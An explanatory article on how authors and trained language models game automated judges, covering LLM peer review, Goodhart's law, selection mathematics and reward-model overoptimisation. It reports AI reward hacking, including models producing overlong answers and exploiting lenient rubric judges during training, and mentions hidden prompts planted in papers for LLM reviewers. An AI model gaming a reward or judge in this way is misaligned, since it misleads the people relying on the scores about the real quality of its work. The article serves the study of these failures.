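# Gaming automated evaluators: when authors write for the judge instead of for quality

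## What does it mean to write for the judge rather than for quality?

Gaming an automated evaluator means raising the score a program gives a piece of work without improving the work, or while improving it much less than the score suggests. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers described this problem under several names before any program could read a scientific paper. It matters more now because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grade essays, computer code, research manuscripts and the answers of other models. An author who can guess what these models score highly can tailor the writing to them.

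*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), a study of AI peer review, follows a manuscript that proposes a way to measure the quality of embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or images) and tests it on two datasets with five methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, reviewed the manuscript using a large machine-learning conference's review form and gave it 3 out of 10, a reject. One of its six criticisms was that two datasets are too few for a leading venue.

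An author who gets that review can run the method on a third dataset. The study instead changed only the presentation, which takes less work. The edited manuscript described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the next review repeated that phrase as a strength. The first review said the paper "addresses a genuine gap", while the second described the same contribution as "the first" of its kind. The overall score rose to 6, a weak accept, and every sub-score rose too, though the datasets, the methods and all the numbers had not changed. The study picked this paper as an illustration, so the three-point increase doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

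The *target* is the quality that an evaluation should measure, such as the soundness of a paper. The *proxy* is the score that people use in its place, here the 3 or the 6. An *automated evaluator*, or *judge*, is any program that scores work, from an essay-scoring engine to a language model told to grade. The *author* is whoever produces the work and can respond to the score, whether a person, a person using a model, or a model in training. *Gaming* is raising the proxy through changes that do not raise the target, or that raise it much less than the score suggests. Adding a third dataset would probably have raised both. The rewording was a *presentation-only edit*, which changes framing, wording or structure but leaves methods, data, proofs and results as they were.

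### How a model grades and how a conference decides

An LLM has no built-in scale for papers, so whoever sets up the grading gives it instructions, a rubric (a list of criteria, often with a description of what earns a low or a high mark on each), a numerical scale and the manuscript. The model, called an *LLM reviewer*, then writes a review and fills in the scores. Some systems ask for one overall number, while *APRES* (2026), a program that revises papers automatically, averages the marks over all the items of its rubric. Because a model usually picks its words partly at random, the same manuscript can get a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. Researchers therefore run a grader several times and average the scores. They can also add a *no-edit control*, scoring the unchanged manuscript again to see how much scores move by chance. Some models also score text written by themselves or by a similar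 model above other text of equal quality, which researchers call *self-preference*. Changes tuned to one judge may not affect a second judge's score; when they raise it too, that is *transfer*.

Many experiments on LLM reviewers use papers and review forms from computer science conferences, which are as important in that field as journals are in others. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose form Sonnet 4.5 filled in above, is one of the largest. Authors submit papers anonymously by a deadline. Typically, three or four researchers each write a review with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, sub-scores for qualities such as soundness and presentation, and an overall rating. The authors may reply, and reviewers may then change their ratings. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and replies and recommends a decision.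 The chair need not follow the average rating, but a paper rated well below the usual level for acceptance is rarely accepted. Most submissions are rejected, and their authors commonly revise them and submit them to the next conference.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated this cycle with LLM reviewers instead of people. Rejected papers were revised using the LLM's own reviews and then resubmitted. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers by human authors, and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers by LLMs. A gain of about a third of a point is much smaller than a jump from 3 to 6, but it can decide the outcome for the many papers near the acceptance threshold. Some of the rise may have nothing to do with the revisions. Rejected papers are selected for low scores, and because scores are noisy, a second score will on average be higher even if the paper hasn't changed. Measuring this effect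 requires rescoring papers without editing them.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, having found that certain measures of the money in circulation moved together with national income. Each country tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets had fared worst. Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018) reproduces, without giving its origin, a first-person account by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on limited observations and no deeper theory. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, a think-tank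 article, he similarly says he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious papers.

The account gives two reasons why a figure becomes unreliable once it is a target. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also like to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they see.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar view independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was achievement tests, whose scores may be a good indicator of what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence.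 Once the scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good indicator and the teaching gets worse.

Campbell cited a school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and defended themselves by arguing that a higher score was the agreed goal. In the terms used above, they denied that there was any target behind the proxy. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the vote counts, despite elaborate precautions, but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had only recently been used for political decisions. On this view, the pressure on a number comes from the decisions that depend on it, so an LLM's opinion of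 a manuscript is a safer guide when no decision depends on it.

Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist, wrote the version that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. She had degree classes in mind. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less one can learn about any one student from that grade.

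These are different claims, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's is about a correlation, and it predicts that using the correlation for control will break it whether or not anybody cheats. Campbell's is about people with something to gain. It says that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more it will be corrupted and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Strathern's wording leaves out the statistics and any matter of degree, and taken literally it means a measure becomes worthless as soon as it becomes a target. That seems too strong, since an exam that everybody crams for can still separate strong students from weak ones, only less well. Campbell's version is probably the closest fit for peer review, because authors have careers at stake and the distortion he describes would mean papers written for a model instead of for other scientists.

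In current usage, *Goodhart's law* covers all of this. It states that a measure loses its value as a measure when someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines it more tightly, as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this. The paper adds that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy. This *optimisation pressure* may be the number of candidate versions tried, the rounds of revision or the amount of training. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy past the point where progress towards the goal stops or reverses.

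Goodhart later applied his own law to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a prediction model that is trained on clean data and then used on people who can alter their inputs at a cost. In a simple version, the model adds *b* points for each unit of some feature, and altering that feature by *a* units costs *ca*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A person keeps altering the feature until the cost of one more unit equals the points it adds, which happens at *a* = *b*/*c*. The score has then risen by *b*²/*c*, so doubling the weight quadruples the inflation, although nothing the model should predict has changed. For costs of this kind, Hennessy and Goodhart's abstract states that the total distortion across all features is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

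When the author is a machine, researchers use two further terms. *Specification gaming* is satisfying the letter of a stated objective while missing its purpose, and *reward hacking* is specification gaming by a system trained or run to obtain a reward. The classic example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more frequent. As TDWI (2026), a trade publisher on data and analytics, retells it, an agent in a simulated boat race learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and did not complete the race. The agent didn't need to intend to cheat, because training rewarded only the bonuses, which were a proxy for the target of winning the race. For language models, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences to score text, and a model in training can game that score much as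 the boat agent gamed its bonuses.

### Four things an author may do

An author who wants a higher score may improve the work, by running a missing experiment or repairing a proof, or may explain it better, so that readers see its existing merit. The author may also exploit the judge's tastes by adding whatever the grader rewards, whether or not it helps anyone understand the research. Or the author may deceive, by making up results or by hiding instructions to the model in the file, where a human reader will not notice them.

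In principle, one can check for both improvement and deception. If a revision leaves the methods, data, proofs and results unchanged, it has not improved the research. If a paper reports a number with no experiment behind it or its file contains invisible text, it is deceptive. *Review Arcade* (2026), an experiment in which an LLM rewrites papers in response to LLM reviews, separates its conditions in a similar way. A constrained version of the rewriter is allowed to make only superficial edits, a default version has more freedom, and an adversarial version has explicit permission to fabricate evidence and misrepresent facts. After ten rounds of constrained edits, scores had risen for 36% of the papers and fallen for 22%. The study describes the question of whether the gains came from better papers or from gaming as "harder to answer".

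Explaining the research better and exploiting the judge are hard to tell apart on the page. Both change the words and leave the research alone, and every sentence may be true in either case. Telling judges to ignore the writing wouldn't solve this, because clarity and exposition are legitimate review criteria, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out. A judge is therefore not faulty just because its score changes with the presentation. *APRES*, which rests on this idea, rewrites a paper's text but may not change its tables of results. Its developers expect it to help most where bad writing kept reviewers from seeing a paper's worth. If they are right about such a paper, the higher score corrects a mistake. But their evidence for this is a rise in the score predicted by their own rubric, and a rewriter that only exploited the rubric would produce the same rise.

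Whether adding the phrase "complementary data regimes" counts as writing for the judge depends on why the researchers chose their two datasets. If they chose one because it was small and noisy and the other because it was large and clean, but forgot to mention it, the phrase gives the reader accurate information about the design, and some increase in the score is fair. If they used those datasets because they had them at hand, the phrase presents a shortage of data as a deliberate choice. The manuscript could be identical in both cases, so a judge with only the text cannot tell them apart. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* classifies its own case as manipulation because the LLM reviewer accepted the appearance of an answer as an answer. That seems right for most of the gain, since the complaint was about too little evidence and the edit added none.

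An author's motive also doesn't determine whether a revision is gaming. Someone may polish an introduction purely for the score and end up with a clearer paper, while someone who accepts a model's suggestions in good faith may end up with a paper that only the model rates higher. The definition of gaming therefore depends on how much the proxy rises compared with the target, regardless of intent. Applying it requires a measure of the target that doesn't come from the judge in question, such as comparisons by experts who don't know which version is the original.

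## Why does a score stop tracking quality once it is optimised?

An LLM reviewer's score can be informative about ordinary manuscripts but misleading about manuscripts revised to raise it. How misleading it is depends on what besides quality affects the score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their model, a *regulator* has a goal but can observe only a metric, and acts on that metric. In peer review the regulator is the conference or journal, the goal is to publish sound work, and the metric is the reviewer's score.

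### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. Any inexact score contains some error, and the highest score tends to contain a large one. Suppose an author has a model write 100 drafts of a paper, grades them all and submits the one with the highest score. That draft is probably one of the better ones, but the grader probably also overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

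*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its usual relationship to quality no longer holds. Among ordinary submissions, papers with more ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributed) may well be better papers. A grader that rewards ablations then works well on papers with three or eight of them. A manuscript with sixty, added for the score, is far outside that range, and its readers may struggle to find the main result. The metric may have been a simplification that was accurate only over the observed range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change in behaviour is sharp.

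*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator acts on a correlation and breaks it by doing so. Careful researchers tend to run sound experiments and also to write frank limitations sections, so such a section is a sign of a sound paper. If a conference makes the section compulsory, every paper will have one and it will no longer distinguish sound papers, even though the experiments are no better or worse than before. This can happen without anyone cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and choosing answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

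In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. Sometimes the agent exploits a selection rule that it knows the regulator will use. In other cases the regulator's own incentive produces the behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a Cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the simplest model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. That describes an author who wants to do good research and now also wants a high score. If this author adds a limitations section to a careless paper because the grader rewards one, the correlation breaks for the same reason as before. Manheim and Garrabrant still class the case as adversarial because the author, not the conference, made the change.

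An online post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The complaint about breadth is fair for manuscripts. Almost anything an author does to please a grader counts as adversarial, so we can't tell from the label whether the work will get better, stay the same or get worse. That depends on how the score diverges from quality, which we can calculate exactly in the regressional case.

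### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Let *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *S* is the score, *Q* the quality and *E* the error. Assume that *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, that *Q* has variance 1 and that *E* has variance σ². Quality is then measured in standard deviations from the average draft, and a draft with *Q* = 1 is better than about 84% of drafts. Given a score *s*, the probability density of quality *q* is proportional to

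exp(−*q*²/2) × exp(−(*s* − *q*)²/2σ²)

The left-hand factor is small when the quality is extreme and the right-hand factor is small when the error is extreme. Since the combined exponent is quadratic in *q*, this is another normal curve, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives −*q* + (*s* − *q*)/σ² = 0, and therefore

expected quality given *s* = *s*/(1 + σ²)

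Quality accounts for half of the variance in drafts' scores when the error varies as much as quality does (σ² = 1), but only a fifth when the error variance is four times as large (σ² = 4).

The author with 100 drafts submits the one that scores highest. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With σ² = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the submitted draft scores about 3.55 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.77. With σ² = 4, the standard deviation is √5, so the submitted draft scores about 5.61 but has an expected quality of only about 1.12. Selecting with the noisier grader therefore gives a higher score but a worse paper, on average. The draft with the highest actual quality has an expected quality of about 2.51.

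Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), citing work by Smith and Winkler, explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimation even if each estimate is unbiased. The paper concludes that optimising a measure of success, "however weakly", makes one more likely to miss the target. The i.i.d. noise above doesn't support that conclusion. The winner of 100 drafts is much better than the average draft, whose quality is zero, and with σ² = 1 the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts is better still, at about 2.29. Noise alone inflates the winning score without making the work worse, so the author is right to submit the winner of the 100 drafts, though its score of 3.55 overstates its quality.

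Averaging several runs of a grader shrinks only the random part of *E*. Another part comes from stable biases, such as higher scores for a certain kind of introduction, and is the same on every run. An author who picks the best of 100 drafts by average score will still pick one that fits the grader's biases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also consider normal errors, but examine how well score and quality correlate among only the candidates that pass a threshold. The correlation falls to zero as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly. This is compatible with the rising quality described above, because the drafts that pass a high threshold are good as a group, even though the differences between their scores become less and less useful for identifying the best one.

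### When large errors are not rare enough

The benign result depends on the error distribution. Under a normal distribution, very large errors are so much rarer than moderate ones that a draft can hardly get an extreme score without also being good. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so very large errors occasionally occur.

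Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. To pass a threshold of 2, the best possible draft needs an error above 1 and the worst needs one above 2. If errors are normal with variance 1, the best draft is about 7 times as likely to pass. If they follow a power law, where the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^2.5, it is about 5.7 times as likely. At a threshold of 10, the best draft needs an error above 9 and the worst needs one above 10. The best draft is then nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass with normal errors, but only 1.3 times as likely with power-law errors. When errors are heavy-tailed, good and bad drafts are almost equally likely to pass a high enough threshold.

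Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They treat the score as quality plus an independent error, and select everything that scores above a threshold. If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the quality, the expected quality of the selected work returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. Selecting with a very high threshold is then no better than not selecting at all, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without bound instead. Intuitively, a very large sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones.

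El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, the expected quality of the selected candidates first rises on the way to that limit, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average for unselected candidates. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. Exponential errors, which lie between the normal and power-law cases, give the weak version, in which quality rises and then levels off. In the strong case, score and quality correlate negatively among the top candidates. A poor draft needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a higher minimum tend to exceed it by more, so the poor drafts that get through tend to score higher than the good ones.

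El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, choosing a smaller share of the candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With ρ = 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which a grader of manuscripts is unlikely to reach. But the rule comes from a calculation for small power-law errors and bounded quality, so it should be applied elsewhere only with care. When they let quality follow a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection in their example became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. When quality had the heavier tail, selection by score worked extremely well. If a few manuscripts are vastly better than all the others, even a grader that makes some very large errors can find them.

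Strictly speaking, review scores can't have heavy tails, because they stop at 10. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case in its mathematical form. The same rise and fall can still occur over the range an author might reach. A hypothetical grader ranks drafts perfectly by quality, with one flaw. One draft in a thousand, good or bad, contains something that earns it the top mark, which no other draft gets. The table gives the expected quality of the winning draft for this grader and for the two noisy ones above.

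| Drafts tried | Error variance 1 | Error variance 4 | Perfect except for a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The flawed grader is the best of the three when choosing among up to 100 drafts. Among 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the flaw and wins regardless of its quality, and among 10,000 this is nearly certain. The usual validation, which checks how well scores correlate with quality over ordinary drafts, would not reveal the problem. If the top mark is five standard deviations above the average, the flawed grader's correlation is about 0.99, compared with 0.71 and 0.45 for the noisy graders.

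### Errors that depend on quality

All these results, apart from the flawed grader, assume that a draft's error has nothing to do with its quality. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. They examined the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, their theory would predict that optimising hard against such models is harmless. Earlier experiments with other reward models had found that it does harm, and they think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on quality. (They also allow that a better search might turn up heavy tails, or that the models in those experiments had them.)

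One of their examples shows that even a slight dependence between a grader's errors and a paper's quality can stop the score from tracking quality. Applied to manuscripts, the example is a grader that scores very good and very bad papers exactly but makes errors on middling ones. These errors average zero and are normally distributed, so there are no heavy tails anywhere. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling papers, because a middling paper with a lucky error is more common than a paper good enough to get the same score without an error. However strict the selection, the expected quality of the selected papers can't rise beyond the middling range.

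El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the lowest-quality candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. The expected quality of the selected candidates then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. Fabricated papers may be an actual example. A real experiment limits how impressive an honest paper can look, while invented results have no such limit, so a grader that cannot detect fabrication may make its largest errors on the papers that deserve the lowest scores. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), formalises the law without the independence assumption.

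### Features that the score leaves out

A score can also mislead by leaving out something that matters, even if it measures the rest accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valued attributes and limited resources, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An optimiser is given a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the optimiser can raise the proxy by taking resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum.

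Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they put those two in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, which leaves room for diversity and well-being of about 6.8 each. The proxy is 4 and the total value is about 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the proxy and the total value both rise until all four attributes reach 5. The proxy is then 10 and the total value is 20, the highest possible. Shifting more resources still raises the proxy but lowers the total value. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with revenue and engagement at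 about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy has then reached its maximum of 14.1, but the total value is also 14.1, less than the 17.6 at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising a score eventually drives total value below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the score omits must be able to fall far enough. The second condition is doubtful for a manuscript, since an author can do no worse on a proof than leave it out. The more modest version, in which value rises and then falls by a limited amount, seems a better fit.

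A page limit is a resource constraint of this kind. If a grader rewards a clear statement of the contribution and a large number of experiments but doesn't check proofs, replacing a paragraph of proof with a paragraph about experiments raises the score. If the paper had too few experiments, the first such changes may improve it, but later ones remove steps that a reader needs. A more precise grader wouldn't help, nor would averaging over more runs, because the grader may already be measuring the clarity of the statement and the number of experiments accurately.

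In the example, total value peaks when all four attributes reach 5, because their *sensitivities* are then equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource spent on it, which here is 1/(2*x*) for an attribute at level *x*. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, against about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises total value. Once all four have reached 5, moving more lowers it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps on the currently most sensitive attributes increase total value, provided that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A person can take a series of such steps by stopping every so often to choose new proxy attributes.

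Holding the omitted attributes fixed also works in the model, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. The rule that *APRES* may not change a paper's tables of results partly does this, since it protects the numbers but not the explanations around them.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of a proxy that never misleads, however hard it is optimised. A *policy* is a way of behaving, which may include random choices. A proxy is *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy value can never reduce the true reward.

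This condition is much harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a policy can choose between drafts at random. Suppose three drafts have true qualities of 0, 4 and 10 and scores of 0, 6 and 10, so the scores rank them correctly. Submitting the middle draft gives a quality of 4 and a score of 6. Tossing a coin between the worst and best drafts gives an average quality of 5 and an average score of 5. Switching from the coin toss to the middle draft therefore raises the score but lowers the quality. To rule out every such reversal, the scores must match the qualities in relative spacing as well as order.

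Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if the agent can choose only among policies that are close to optimal.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In this setting, a reward can safely omit rooms as long as their combined value is no greater than that of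 any single room it includes. A grading rubric that covers soundness but omits a dozen smaller virtues could easily fail this test.

Even an unhackable proxy can be gamed, because the definition rules out a higher score with lower quality but allows a higher score with the same quality. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the kitchen, but the owner still has one clean room. Similarly, presentation-only edits can raise a manuscript's score without changing the research, and a guarantee of unhackability would not prevent them.

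A proxy can be hackable without ever being hacked, because a single reversed pair is enough to make it hackable, even if no optimiser would ever come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" for a related reason. Under that definition, a brilliant paper with a low score counts as much as a poor paper with a high one, although an author who pursues high scores is unlikely to write a brilliant paper that scores low.

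*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the optimised policy with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in its proofs, describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. For manuscripts, the natural base policy is the author's ordinary way of writing, so hacking would mean producing worse papers than the author ordinarily does. This seems a sensible definition of harm, but it too leaves out the edit that gains three points without making the paper better or worse.

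### Light and heavy optimisation

These models give fairly similar predictions for light optimisation. If an author picks the highest-scoring of a few drafts that differ for ordinary reasons, that draft will probably be better than the average one, though by less than its score suggests. Small shifts towards a feature the paper lacks should also help.

This applies less to edits made to raise the score. Choosing among existing papers by whether they have a frank limitations section tends to pick out careful researchers, but adding such a section to a careless paper doesn't improve its experiments. In the causal case, the score can stop tracking quality from the first edit.

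Under heavy optimisation, the models' predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about the error. Quality may keep rising, level off, return to the average or fall below where it began. A correlation measured on ordinary manuscripts can't be used to predict which will happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system, in which the test used to choose an algorithm underestimates how much recommendations change users' tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test results and true performance correlated at 0.8. The algorithm with the best test result had a true performance of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. They describe this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems, and I would treat the table above the same way when considering any actual grader.

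It is also hard to say how much optimisation counts as heavy. The number of drafts is a poor measure unless the author generates them blindly, as the table assumes. An author working blindly needs 1,000 drafts for a 63% chance of hitting the rare flaw, but an author who has read the grader's reviews and correctly guessed what triggers the flaw needs only one. A program that revises a paper in response to each review is in between, so a few rounds of revision may apply more pressure than hundreds of random drafts.

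Developers often measure optimisation pressure by *KL divergence*, which is how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's, and penalise large values during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. A model can reach any average reward, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, by behaving exactly as before almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous reward. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the model's outputs may be no better than the original's. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

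In all of these models, the score keeps rising whether quality is rising, flat or falling, so finding the turning point requires a separate measurement of quality.

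## What happens when a language model is trained against an automated judge?

In reinforcement learning with an automated judge, the judge scores a language model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. After thousands of requests, the model writes whatever the judge rewards. Developers use this method for essays, stories and medical advice because no program can check such work the way a test suite checks code.

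### How the true score rises and falls

Paying people to rate a model's answers at every stage of training is expensive. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human raters. This *gold* model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), picked one answer from each pair it was shown. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores, which the optimisation did not use.

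They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, as with the author who submits the best of 100 drafts. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to update the model itself. In both cases they measured the distance *d* from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

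Setting the gold score of the starting model to zero, the researchers found that two simple formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it again. Each method has its own α and β.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. It returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times the distance, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. If the best-of-n gold score peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula implies that doubling the distance, and so losing the whole gain, would take the best of about 5 million. The researchers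 chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so 5 million is far outside the tested range.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across proxy sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on β, so a small reduction in β can change it a lot. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the proxy also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, and the larger one gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

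They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent, normally distributed noise alone could not produce it.

One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about the swirling winds and sharp debris of a tornado. The proxy's score rose to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a formal definition of a pothole, which got 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. Scores on single questions don't follow the average curve closely. But the gold model scored an authoritative wrong answer above the right one, so the whole design is limited by the fact that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want.

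### Length and completeness

The previous section's example of a reward model that learns to score length has occurred in practice. In other experiments, the same OpenAI researchers saw optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to judge answers to factual questions by checking them against a known solution, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The paper warns that weaker judges may still pass overlong wrong answers as correct, but does not measure how often this happens.

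Rubrics are another attempt to tie the reward to substance. Each request comes with its own list of criteria, the judge marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On single criteria, the panel's members agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

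With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met since the last check and calculated what share all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

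The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number, because a model in training gains only from errors in its favour. It therefore has far more to exploit in a lenient judge than in a harsh one with the same overall accuracy. Measured against the panel's majority verdict on science questions before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 20% of criteria and wrongly rejected about 4%.

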